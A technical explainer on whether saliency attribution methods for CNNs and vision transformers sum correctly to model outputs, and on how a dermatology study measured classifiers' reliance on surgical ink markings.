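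With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the −3 of $h_2$ splits into −6 and +3, which still sum to −3. But without its bias, $h_1$ has no negative contributions, so its 12 becomes 24 with nothing to subtract, unless the software handles that case separately. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their practical rules do not conserve relevance at each layer and don't regard this as a major drawback. That view is reasonable for ranking input variables, but the clinic wants to sum the attributions.

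### DeepLIFT's rule

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, on the image and on the baseline, and passes back the difference between the two outputs. Writing $\bar z_{ij}$ for a contribution on the baseline, its Rescale rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} - \bar z_{ij}}{\sum_k (z_{kj} - \bar z_{kj})}\,R_j.$$

A bias is the same for the image $x$ and the baseline $x'$, so it cancels when DeepLIFT takes the difference between the two runs. At each layer the relevance sums to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is the summation-to-delta property. In the network with the added bias, the output is 3 for a zero baseline and 12 for the image. DeepLIFT assigns the pixels 2 and 7, which sum to the required 9.

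The two methods diverge when a neuron is off on the baseline and on for the image. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which had no fixed ratio between its gradient×input sum and its output, is an example:

| Image | Output | LRP sum, bias in the denominator | DeepLIFT attributions | DeepLIFT sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1.33, 0.67 | 2 |
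| (10, 10) | 29 | 30 | 19.33, 9.67 | 29 |

The output on the baseline is zero, so DeepLIFT is complete for all three images. In effect, it replaces the slope of each activation function with its average slope between the baseline and the image. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well with a fraction of the computation.

Completeness fails on networks that multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Its output is 4 at (3, 2) and 0 at the zero baseline, so the attributions should sum to 4. Their formula for DeepLIFT assigns 4 to each input, which gives a sum of 8.

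### Attention and layer normalisation

In 2017, multiplying activations together was a special case found mainly in recurrent networks, but it is now routine because transformers multiply and divide activations in every block. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token.

The proof that gradient×input is complete without biases relied on $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Products and quotients break this condition, because doubling both inputs quadruples a product and leaves a quotient unchanged. With inputs of 6 and 2, the product is 12, but gradient×input assigns 12 to each factor, for a total of 24. The quotient is 3, but the attributions are 3 and −3, which sum to 0. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the general version, with bias terms included, in which the total doubles at a product and vanishes at a quotient.

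Layer normalisation is close to a quotient. It subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation at test time, it computes both from the current image. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient×input keeps only the fraction

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}}$$

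of the relevance that enters such a layer from above, where $\epsilon$ is the layer's own stabiliser. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through.

Attention lets each token receive information from the others. It computes a match score between a query and each token, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. Each token therefore affects the output both as a value in the average and through the weights. Suppose a query of 1 meets tokens of 2 and 0, and each match score is the query times the token. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 1.76. Gradient×input assigns 2.18 to the first token, 0 to the second and 0.42 to the query. These add up to 2.60, which exceeds the output by 0.84. Ali and colleagues derive this surplus as twice the covariance between the match scores and the token values,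 times the gradient from above. In this example the covariance is 0.42 and the gradient is 1, which gives 2 × 0.42 = 0.84.

They fix both layers by treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Each layer is then linear, so the basic LRP rule applies. In the example, the first token gets the whole 1.76. The change takes a few calls in the code. On a text model, explanations took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for gradient×input. However, the query gets no credit, although it determined where the attention went.

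AttnLRP, a set of rules from 2024, does give credit to the weights. At a product it assigns half the relevance to each factor. The half that goes to the attention weights $A_i$ then passes through the softmax to the match scores $Z_i$:

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

In the example, 0.88 goes directly to the first token and 0.88 to the weights, but the softmax rule turns the second 0.88 into 0.21. The total is 1.09, or 62% of the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as conserving relevance locally. The halving step does conserve it, but this example shows that the softmax step does not always do so.

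You and colleagues found a different problem with halving, which is that the attributions depend on how a program groups a product. For 2 × 3 × 4, multiplying 2 and 3 first gives attributions of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Both sets sum to 24, but if the third input were the inked pixel, the artefact share would be 50% in one program and 25% in the other. They trained a small attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits and ran it with both groupings. The two versions compute the same function, yet their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79.

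### Comparing sums with outputs

Testing whether these losses matter in a trained network requires many different images, whereas the VGG-19 plot compared the labels of a single image.

Ali and colleagues ran such a test on two transformers. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative with 81.3% accuracy. The other, a two-layer graph transformer, recognised handwritten digits from superpixels (small patches of similar pixels) with 97.2% accuracy. For each example, they plotted the output score against the sum of the attributions over the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer.

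The sums from their LRP rules followed the outputs closely on both networks, with mild deviations that they explained by biases. The gradient×input sums followed the outputs much less closely, and on the digits they were "almost anticorrelated" with them, so an image with a high score tended to have a low attribution total. If the same happened on skin photographs, the clinic's sum would give the least weight to the photographs with the highest scores. The evidence is scatter plots without correlation coefficients, and both networks are small by current standards.

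Mehri and colleagues tested larger networks, running seven vision transformers on 100 random ImageNet images. For each image, they computed the absolute difference between the predicted class's logit and the sum of the attributions. The average error was 216.1 for the LRP rules of Ali and colleagues, and even gradient×input did better, at 8.3. A map of zeros would have an error equal to the size of the logit, so an error in the hundreds means that the sums were far too large in magnitude.

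One network, EVA2-S, accounts for most of that average. Its error was 1,233, while the mean over the other six was about 47. EVA2-S contains layers that multiply two branches of the network together, and Ali and colleagues have no rule for these. If the relevance doubled at each of these layers, the total would grow very quickly. AttnLRP, which halves the relevance at products, had an error of 2.2 on the same network, which supports this explanation. But this can't fully explain the errors, since the error was also 139 on BEiT2-L. The close match in the original paper therefore does not hold for other transformers, and anyone planning to sum LRP maps should check the totals on their own classifier.

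Integrated gradients had an average error of 6.2 with 50 steps, although it is complete in theory. This is partly because layer normalisation concentrates much of the change in output in a short stretch near the zero baseline, where evenly spaced steps miss it.

Mehri and colleagues' method had an error of 0.0 on all seven networks. It holds the attention weights, the divisors and the gates inside the activation functions constant, halves the gradient where two branches meet in a product, and adds the bias terms from the full-gradient identity. The measurement agrees with a proof, so the small number of images is not a concern. However, part of the total attribution goes to the biases rather than the pixels.

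Their other results show that a method can rank image patches well even if its attributions don't sum to the right total. They deleted patches in order of attribution and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. The LRP rules with the error of 216.1 scored 39.8 on this test, while gradient×input, with its much smaller error, scored 30.7 (higher is better).

### Better localisation, worse totals

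Many newer vision transformers progressively merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended LRP to these designs by sorting their operations into four types, each with its own rule for conserving relevance. When they compared the two ways of handling attention, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, and holding the attention weights constant kept 0.82.

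On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the softmax rule located objects better but more than doubled the completeness error. The formula suggests why, since the terms in its brackets sum to zero over all the tokens. Before the multiplication by $Z_i$, the rule therefore raises some tokens by exactly as much as it lowers others, which sharpens the map's contrast but does not pass on a fixed total. Nishankar and colleagues call the result a contrast-enhanced heuristic and chose the constant weights as their default.

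For the clinic that is the right choice, because the artefact mask already marks where the ink is. There is also some evidence that constant weights divide the total better. You and colleagues compared attributions with the effect of removing one word at a time from movie reviews. On one dataset the correlation was 0.52 with constant weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP, but on a second dataset the correlations were nearly equal (0.26 and 0.25).

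The 0.82 is an average, but the clinic needs the ratio for each image because, as with competitive gradient×input, artefact sums would be comparable only if every photograph kept about the same fraction of its total.

The full HiLRP method loses more relevance on the way to the pixels. Its rules conserve relevance between tokens to within rounding error in a reference implementation, but the pixel attributions summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit on five networks. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to a rule in the first layers that favours positive weights to make the map less noisy. This limitation, which they acknowledge, makes the method less useful for summing attributions over a pixel mask.

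AttnLRP did even worse on the same five networks without the added rules, with attributions that summed to zero on four of them and to 3.08 times the logit on the fifth. The maps still looked fine, with the highest-scoring pixel on the object in 80% to 98% of images. A single normalisation layer that the software fails to recognise is enough to cause such a collapse without an error message. HiLRP's code therefore stops if it finds an unrecognised normalisation layer, and it records the total attribution at every stage of the network.

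The table collects these measurements. The errors from Mehri and colleagues are absolute differences in logits, averaged over the images, with the values for the lowest and highest network in brackets. The figures from Nishankar and colleagues are ratios, where 1 is exact.

| Method | Measured by | Architecture | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights and divisors | Ali and colleagues | Text transformer, graph transformer | Two datasets, number of examples not given | Sums close to outputs |
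| Gradient×input | Ali and colleagues | Graph transformer | Handwritten digits, number not given | Sums almost anticorrelated with outputs |
| The same LRP rules | Mehri and colleagues | Seven vision transformers | 100 images | Error 216.1 (7.8 to 1,233.1) |
| AttnLRP | Mehri and colleagues | Seven vision transformers | 100 images | Error 13.6 (2.2 to 38.2) |
| Full gradients, uncorrected | Mehri and colleagues | Seven vision transformers | 100 images | Error 11.0 (6.7 to 19.8) |
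| Gradient×input | Mehri and colleagues | Seven vision transformers | 100 images | Error 8.3 (1.3 to 13.6) |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Mehri and colleagues | Seven vision transformers | 100 images | Error 6.2 (4.0 to 8.5) |
| LibraGrad with full gradients | Mehri and colleagues | Seven vision transformers | 100 images | Error 0.0 on all |
| AttnLRP's softmax rule | Nishankar and colleagues | Vision transformer | 200 images | Kept 0.29 |
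| Constant attention weights | Nishankar and colleagues | Vision transformer | 200 images | Kept 0.82 |
| AttnLRP without added rules | Nishankar and colleagues | Five newer vision transformers | 100 images | 0.00 on four, 3.08 on one |
| HiLRP, summed at the pixels | Nishankar and colleagues | Five newer vision transformers | 100 images | 0.13 to 0.77 |

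## How the skin-ink study normalised artefact saliency

Few such measurements existed in 2019, when Pfau and colleagues tried to quantify how much surgical ink influences skin classifiers. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) had just shown that the influence can be large. A classifier approved in Europe as a medical device correctly classified 90 of 107 harmless moles as benign, but only 49 of the same moles when the skin had pen marks. That experiment requires photographs of every lesion with and without ink. Pfau and colleagues wanted a measure for ordinary datasets, where each lesion has only one photograph and an ink-free one can't be taken later. Their method, global saliency, requires only the photographs, a mask of the inked pixels and a saliency map.

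### Photographs, masks and models

The dataset has 12,563 clinical photographs in seven diagnostic classes, with diagnoses confirmed by tissue examination. The researchers held back a tenth for validation. Ink, which marks the site of a biopsy, appears in about two thirds of the photographs. They built three training sets:

- The baseline set contains all the training photographs, so the ink rate differs between diagnoses.
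- The ink-only set draws on the 8,319 photographs with more than 100 pixels of ink. Since all of them have ink, its presence says nothing about the diagnosis.
- The unbiased set adds uninked photographs to the inked ones, half as many as there are inked ones in each class. This gives every diagnosis the same ink rate.

The table gives the share of photographs with ink for each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Baseline set | Unbiased set | Ink-only set |
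|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis | 76% | 66% | 100% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% | 66% | 100% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% | 66% | 100% |
| Other | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 58% | 66% | 100% |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 58% | 66% | 100% |
| Nevus (mole) | 48% | 66% | 100% |

The method for building the unbiased set doesn't quite fit the baseline rates of ink. Of every 100 actinic keratoses, 76 have ink, so the set needs 38 without it, but only 24 exist. Two other classes also have too few uninked images, so the researchers may have used some photographs more than once.

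To find the ink, the researchers trained a segmentation network called BiSeNet on 300 masks. They made each mask by applying three simple rules that pick out ink by hue and intensity, then keeping the result that looked most accurate. On inspection, the network seemed to do as well as a person on about 95% of images, but they had no hand-drawn masks to measure its errors pixel by pixel. Such errors matter most where ink touches the lesion, because if a mask spills onto the lesion, some of the lesion's attributions are counted as the ink's.

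Hand-drawn ink masks now also exist for the public ISIC 2019 dataset. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) went through its 25,331 images, found ink in 621 and outlined it by hand, and three reviewers checked the results. A network like BiSeNet could be tested on these images, but they are somewhat different pictures because they come from dermoscopes, which magnify the skin.

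The classifiers were DenseNet-121 networks, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for 50 epochs, with the rarer diagnoses repeated until all classes had equal weight. The three models performed about equally well, with an AUROC, averaged over classes, of 0.757 for the baseline model, 0.746 for the unbiased one and 0.753 for the ink-only one. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random photograph of a class above a random photograph from outside it. The baseline model did a little worse on inked photographs (0.744) than on uninked ones (0.773), while the unbiased model did about equally well on both (0.746 and 0.744). The baseline model's gap is a hint of ink bias that doesn't depend on saliency maps, but the figures have no confidence intervals.

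### Mean saliency, peak saliency and z-scores

Pfau and colleagues used two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and competitive gradient×input, usually to explain the predicted diagnosis. They then reduced each map to one number. Their main choice, mean saliency, is the average attribution of the inked pixels:

$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A} a_i(x),$$

where $A$ is the artefact mask and $|A|$ the number of pixels in it. Averaging $m$ over the photographs of one diagnosis gives that diagnosis's global saliency.

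The alternative, peak saliency, uses only the ranking of the pixels. It takes the set $P$ of the 2% of pixels with the highest attributions and records what fraction of them lie on ink:

$$n(x) = \frac{|P\cap A|}{|P|}.$$

Peak saliency does not change when a map is multiplied by ten, but it does depend on the area of the ink. If the top pixels were scattered at random, ink covering 10% of the photograph would score 0.10 on average, and ink covering 1% would score 0.01. A thin line covering 0.5% cannot score above 0.25, even if all its pixels are in the top 2%.

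To compare models, the researchers converted mean saliency to z-scores. For each model, they subtracted the mean $\mu$ of all attributions across all images and divided by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Because every photograph under a given model shares the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$, differences between diagnoses keep their relative sizes. Computing z-scores separately for each map would erase differences between photographs.

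Between models, z-scores can hide exactly what the clinic wants to know. Suppose ink covers 10% of the pixels, every inked pixel has the attribution $c$ and every other pixel has 0. Then $\mu = 0.1c$ and $\sigma = 0.3c$, and the ink's z-score is

$$\frac{c - 0.1c}{0.3c} = 3$$

for any positive $c$. A model that relies on ink ten times as heavily gets the same score. The zero point moves too: ink with no attribution at all gets a negative z-score if the average pixel's attribution is positive.

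### A known total, but a different one for each photograph

Pfau and colleagues write that mean saliency can be used directly, without normalisation, if the maps are complete. They define completeness as a map summing to the model's confidence, $\max f(x)$, and rearrange it:

$$\max f(x) - \sum_{i\in A} a_i(x) = \sum_{i\notin A} a_i(x).$$

The confidence minus the artefact sum equals the sum over the rest of the image. If the confidence is 0.9 and the attributions on the ink sum to 0.3, those on the other pixels must sum to 0.6. The artefact sum is therefore part of a known total, which is an advantage over a map in arbitrary units.

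The study describes this as normalising the ink's saliency relative to the rest of the image, but the equation does not give different photographs the same total. With seven diagnoses, the confidence can be anywhere from 1/7 to 1. The table shows three invented photographs with the same artefact sum.

| Photograph | Confidence | Artefact sum | Rest of the image | Artefact share | Inked pixels | Mean saliency |
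|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% | 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% | 10,000 | 0.00003 |

Mean saliency is the same for A and B, although ink accounts for a third of the confidence in one and well over half in the other. In C, the ink contributes as much to the output as in A, but its mean saliency is a tenth as large because there is ten times as much ink. Averaging per inked pixel removes the effect of ink area. This is useful for testing whether a typical inked pixel stands out, and it is a sensible precaution with Grad-CAM, whose broad, non-negative blobs would make a sum grow with the area of the mask. But the clinic wants to know how much the ink changed the output, and averaging discards the total that completeness supplies.

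The equation also leaves out the baseline's output, although seven probabilities average 1/7 even on a black image.

The study notes that the equation fails for perturbation methods, which alter the image and observe the output. Its example is *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019), whose method learns a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each colour value of each pixel. As with other learned masks, the sum measures how much of the image the mask keeps, but completeness requires it to measure confidence. One version of the method looks for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction. Its sum may be smaller for a more confident prediction if a clear-cut lesion can be recognised from fewer pixels. A second version looks for the smallest part whose deletion changes the prediction. For the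 same photograph and classifier, its mask is close to 1 almost everywhere, so the sum is close to the number of colour values.

Pfau and colleagues were right to exclude such masks, but a rule that excluded every method that alters the image would be too broad. Shapley values are complete even though they are computed by switching pixels on and off and recording the output.

### Ink saliency by diagnosis

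The first test was whether global saliency could detect bias in the training data. The baseline model could learn to use ink as a cue because ink rates differ between diagnoses. The other two models could not learn this from the presence of ink. Ink saliency should therefore vary more between diagnoses in the baseline model than in the other two. Mean saliency showed this pattern for both saliency methods, except for the class "Other" in the competitive maps.

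The variance between classes was 0.007 for the baseline model and 0.003 for the unbiased one. The study reports this difference as not significant, with P = 0.33 on Levene's test, which checks whether groups differ in spread. The P-value fits a test on seven class averages per model. With so few values, an ordinary F-test would need one variance to be almost six times the other to find a significant difference. Using z-scores also makes the comparison less reliable, because their variance is the raw variance divided by $\sigma^2$. A model with a few extreme attributions has a large $\sigma$, so its diagnoses would look more alike even if the raw differences between them were as large as the other model's.

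Peak saliency gave the same pattern with Grad-CAM but not with competitive gradient×input, where the baseline model's saliency on ink looked about the same as that of the other two models. Pfau and colleagues leave the reason to further research.

In the baseline model, ink saliency was consistently high for melanoma, and in some of the analyses for nevus or seborrheic keratosis. The ink rates don't explain this. Because training gave all diagnoses equal weight, melanomas made up about 13% of the inked photographs that the model saw and 17% of the uninked ones. Ink was therefore weak evidence against melanoma. The figures for seborrheic keratosis are the same, and for nevus they are 11% and 21%. A model that had learned only these rates would lower its score for all three diagnoses when it saw ink. (Winkler and colleagues suspected the opposite imbalance in the data behind their classifier,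 with ink more common among melanomas.)

The researchers considered three explanations for the bias: the ink rates, differences in how the ink looks, and a resemblance between ink and skin pigment. To test whether the ink's appearance mattered, they trained a model on inked photographs in which they had replaced every uninked pixel with the photograph's average colour. Its accuracy was 28%, no better than always naming the most common diagnosis, so they ruled out this explanation. They concluded that the ink rates seemed to drive the bias, and suggested that melanoma and seborrheic keratosis stood out because ink resembles pigment, though this still needed confirmation. The resemblance is more convincing than the ink rates, because the rates would predict the opposite bias for these two diagnoses and the evidence for their role is the non-significant drop in variance.

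Pfau and colleagues also tested the trained models on photographs in which the average colour replaced everything but the ink. The baseline model kept its original diagnosis for 52% of them. The unbiased model switched to "Other" for 79%, which Pfau and colleagues prefer because "Other" amounts to giving no diagnosis. The models differ much more clearly on this test than in their z-scores, and the test needs no saliency map. However, the average colour may also have carried some information, so the result doesn't prove that the baseline model based its diagnoses on the ink.

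### Ink saliency and wrong diagnoses

The second test checked whether high saliency on ink predicts errors. The researchers sorted the validation photographs by ink saliency and measured accuracy first on the tenth with the least, then on larger and larger shares until all were included. They used models trained on the baseline set plus 8,000 more photographs.

The skin-ink study analysed melanoma and seborrheic keratosis separately from the other diagnoses, because the saliency results suggested that the model used ink as evidence for these two. As photographs with more ink saliency were added, accuracy fell for the other diagnoses (Kendall's τ = −0.889) and rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (τ = 0.806). Kendall's τ runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise, so both trends were nearly unbroken. This is expected if ink pushes the model towards those two diagnoses, because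 the push would raise accuracy on lesions that have them and lower it on the rest.

Both P-values were below 0.0001, but they are probably too small. Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so the accuracies are not independent. A running accuracy that happens to start high will drift down towards the average even if ink saliency is unrelated to errors.

The opposite trends could also arise without any influence from the ink. If the maps explain the predicted diagnosis, and maps for "melanoma" tend to be brighter on ink for some unrelated reason, then high ink saliency merely identifies the photographs that the model calls melanoma. Those predictions are correct for true melanomas and wrong for other lesions, so accuracy rises with ink saliency in the first group and falls in the second. A map can be bright on an artefact for reasons other than the model's reliance on it. *CAMEO* (2026)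 reports that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, consistently highlights a ruler in the corner of skin images and puts this down to the ruler's sharp edges, although it also cites evidence that classifiers do use such artefacts. Comparing only photographs with the same predicted diagnosis could separate the two explanations. If ink causes false melanoma predictions, they should have more ink saliency than correct melanoma predictions.

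To compare the saliency methods, Pfau and colleagues measured the area under the accuracy curve for the whole validation set. If four photographs are sorted by rising ink saliency, and the model classifies the first two correctly and the last two incorrectly, the running accuracies are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5, which average 0.79. In the reverse order, the average is 0.21. A larger area therefore means that ink saliency better identifies the errors. The table combines these results with those of the first test.

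| Saliency method | Summary of each map | Tracked bias in the training set | Predicted the baseline model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive gradient×input | Mean | Yes, except for "Other" | No |
| Competitive gradient×input | Peak | No | Yes, best of the four |
| Grad-CAM | Mean | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Peak | Yes | No |

Peak competitive saliency was the best predictor of errors but the only combination that failed to track the training bias, so the two tests evidently measure different qualities. A map gets a larger area for detecting reliance on ink only if that reliance leads to errors. A model that takes ink as a sign of melanoma will classify inked melanomas correctly, and a faithful map would show high ink saliency on those photographs too, which would reduce its area. The two opposite trends partly cancel over the whole validation set, so a flat curve is weak evidence against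 a map. The study calls these curves preliminary, and they come from a single split of the data. It also states that the opposite trends hold for all the methods and summaries, but the curves it cites do not separate the two groups of diagnoses.

### Does the map sum to the confidence?

Pfau and colleagues rely on Gupta and Arora for the claim that competitive gradient×input is complete. Gupta and Arora's evidence was a plot of summed attributions against logits for one image on VGG-19, but Pfau and colleagues need the sums to equal the confidence on a different network and across thousands of images.

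Ranking photographs by logit can give the opposite order to ranking them by confidence. This can happen with just two photographs and a seven-class network without biases, for which ordinary gradient×input is exactly complete for logits.

| Photograph | Predicted class's logit | Other six logits | Confidence | Attribution sum, explaining the logit | Attribution sum, explaining the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
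| D | 5 | 0 each | 0.96 | 5 | 0.19 |
| E | 10 | 9 each | 0.31 | 10 | 0.21 |

Photograph E has the lower confidence and twice the total. Applying gradient×input to the confidence itself doesn't help, as the last column shows. The proof of completeness for bias-free networks depends on the output doubling when all the pixel values double, and a confidence of 0.96 cannot double. With the softmax derivative from *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, the sum works out as

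$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\Big(z_c - \sum_k p_k z_k\Big),$$

where $c$ is the predicted class. This is the confidence times the amount by which the predicted class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average logit. A theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* has the same form, with unclipped Grad-CAM maps in place of the logits. Gupta and Arora had tried softmax gradients for their own method, and mention in a footnote that these did not work well.

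DenseNet-121 is also a problem because it uses batch normalisation throughout, unlike the standard VGG-19. Hamblin and colleagues found that batch normalisation weakens the relation between sums and logits. Competition between labels then removes part of the remaining total. If seven labels had independent random scores, equally likely to be positive or negative, the chosen label would keep only about 28% of its values.

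Grad-CAM, which the study treats as needing normalisation, was closer to completeness on this network. DenseNet-121 ends in average pooling and a single linear layer, so a Grad-CAM map of the activations entering the pooling sums to the logit minus its bias, as long as negative values aren't clipped.

Pfau and colleagues checked the assumption on their own models. They reasoned that if maps sum to the confidence, two models with the same distribution of confidences must also have the same distribution of global saliency. They compared the unbiased and ink-only models using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the two models' values for each photograph and tests whether one model's values tend to be higher. They found no significant difference in confidence (P = 0.67) but a clear difference in competitive saliency (P < 0.0001). They concluded that saliency must be normalised separately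 for each model, even when the confidences are comparable.

The study defines global saliency over only the inked pixels, so the result of this test does not rule out the study's version of completeness. Two models can both have a confidence of 0.8 and complete maps while one assigns 0.3 to the ink and the other 0.1. The result would rule out completeness if the saliency values were sums over whole images, because complete maps would make those sums equal to the confidences, and both tests would have returned the same P-value.

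The study calls the tested values "image-aggregated", which suggests they were aggregated over whole images. But its test statistics imply a sample of roughly 860 photographs, close to the number of inked photographs in a tenth of the dataset, so the values may have been ink saliency instead. If so, the test found that two equally confident models differ in their saliency on ink. Global saliency is supposed to detect such differences, and normalising each model separately could erase them.

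The P-value of 0.67 is also weaker evidence of equal confidence than it looks. If one model gave every photograph a confidence of 0.6 and the other alternated between 0.4 and 0.8, the differences would cancel and the test would not detect that the distributions are quite different.

Even if the sums did cover whole images, normalising by model would fully correct the totals only if each model's totals were off by a constant factor. With gradient×input, the factor can change from photograph to photograph, as it did for the single neuron with a bias, and a single $\sigma$ cannot correct that. Plotting the summed attributions against the outputs for many photographs, as Ali and colleagues later did for transformers, would have shown whether the factor was constant.

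In their next paper, *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021), most of the same researchers use a measure that does not depend on completeness. They look for the direction in a layer's activations that distinguishes images with some property, such as high contrast, from other images. They then move each image's activations a fixed step in that direction and record how much the class's probability changes. Every score is a difference between two probabilities, so it has the same unit in every image.

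They also checked the scores against measured changes in a classifier's predictions. They trained the classifier on tissue slides after raising the contrast of the cancerous samples, then changed the contrast of each validation image by 3% and compared the predictions before and after. In 92% of image pairs, their method correctly identified which image's prediction was more sensitive to contrast, compared with 45% for an earlier method that used only gradients. The ink study had no photographs of the same lesion with and without ink, so it had no comparable check on its saliency values.

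## Ways of combining attributions over a dataset

If the maps are complete, the clinic can sum the attributions over the artefact in each image and average those sums, instead of averaging the per-pixel means used in the ink study. This average is then part of a total that anyone can check against the classifier's outputs.

### Averaging region sums

Divide every photograph into regions that cover it without overlapping, say ink, lesion and bare skin. Let $S_R(x)$ be the sum of the attributions in region $R$, so that $S_{\text{ink}}(x)$ is the artefact sum. If the map is complete, the region sums of one photograph add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Averaging over $N$ photographs and swapping the order of the two sums gives

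$$\sum_R \bar S_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N f(x^{(j)}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N f(x'^{(j)}), \qquad \bar S_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N S_R(x^{(j)}).$$

The average region sums add up to the mean output minus the mean baseline output. For example, if the mean log-odds is 1.2 for the photographs and −0.3 for the baseline, the averages must add up to 1.5. They might be 0.25 for ink, 0.95 for the lesion and 0.3 for bare skin.

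A photograph without ink has an artefact sum of zero, and the equation holds only if the average includes these zeros. Hinns and Martens (2025) define averages with and without such zeros in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, which extends the ink study's per-pixel mean to many named segments, such as a Chihuahua's eyes and ears. Their "relative" average covers only the images that contain a segment, while their "absolute" average counts the other images as zero. If two thirds of the photographs have ink and their mean artefact sum is 0.3, the mean over all photographs is 0.2. The clinic may want both numbers, since 0.3 describes the ink's contribution in a typical inked photograph and 0.2 describes its contribution to the dataset's total.

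*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) applies the same equation to the probability of the correct label. The mean of that probability is the accuracy the classifier would have if it sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely label. The baseline term is the accuracy it would have if it sampled from its probabilities for a different, randomly chosen example. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) uses the same rule and interprets a feature's average attribution as its share of the accuracy. Suppose the correct diagnosis has a mean probability of 0.70 on the images and 0.50 on the baselines, and the ink's average attribution is −0.03. The average attributions of the other regions must then add up to 0.23, and the ink accounts for a loss of three percentage points in this kind of accuracy.

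### Conditions for comparing the sums

The equation holds for any collection of complete maps, even one whose average would be meaningless because it mixes log-odds with probabilities or, less obviously, mixes target classes. Suppose ink raises the log-odds of "malignant" by 0.5 in every photograph. If all the maps explain "malignant", the mean artefact sum is 0.5. If each map explains the predicted class, as in most of the ink study, the artefact sum is +0.5 for photographs that the classifier calls malignant and −0.5 for those it calls benign. With equal numbers of each, the mean is zero, although the ink has the same effect in every photograph.

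Attributions can also be computed for each image's correct class. The sign of the artefact sum then shows whether ink moved the output towards the correct diagnosis or away from it. This helps in studying errors, but these sums shouldn't be averaged with those for "malignant".

The same rule should set the baseline for every photograph, whether the baseline is one shared image or a clean-skin copy of each one. If one hospital's photographs have a black baseline and another's have blurred copies, a difference between the hospitals' attributions could come from the baselines alone.

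Finally, the completeness error should be small and unrelated to the artefact. Random errors largely average out over thousands of photographs, but errors that depend on the ink do not. Suppose a method's total is 0.2 too low in every inked photograph and correct in the others. In the ink study's baseline training set, 76% of actinic keratoses and 48% of moles had ink, so the mean totals would be too low by 0.152 and 0.096. The gap of 0.056 would look like a difference between the diagnoses. Plotting the completeness error against the area of ink would reveal the problem, but the average error over the dataset would not.

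### Regions and pixel positions

The equation still holds if each region is a single pixel position, such as row 80, column 120. But in ordinary photographs, that position may show ink in one image, the lesion in another and bare skin in a third. Its average attribution is a correct term in the sum, but it mixes attributions for different things. An artefact mask avoids this because it covers the ink in each image, wherever the surgeon drew it.

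Averaging by position makes sense when the images are aligned, meaning that each pixel shows the same relative position on the imaged object. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021) give the example of wide-field photographs of the retina in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*. After they mirrored the images of right eyes, the average of 1,714 images still showed the optic disc, the bright spot where the blood vessels pass through the retina. Brain scans are also aligned once software has fitted them to a common template. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (Lelièvre and Chen, 2024) restricts its dataset-wide method to aligned data and excludes ordinary picture classification, because a cat, for example, can appear anywhere in a picture.

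Engelmann and colleagues multiplied each Grad-CAM map by the predicted probability of the disease, then averaged the maps over the images that show that disease. They weighted the maps because those for low-confidence predictions are very noisy. The weighting is reasonable for finding which regions a classifier uses, but it would distort a measurement of ink's effect. If ink lowered the probability of melanoma from 0.9 to 0.2 in one photograph, that photograph's map would be multiplied by only 0.2, although the ink did the most damage there.

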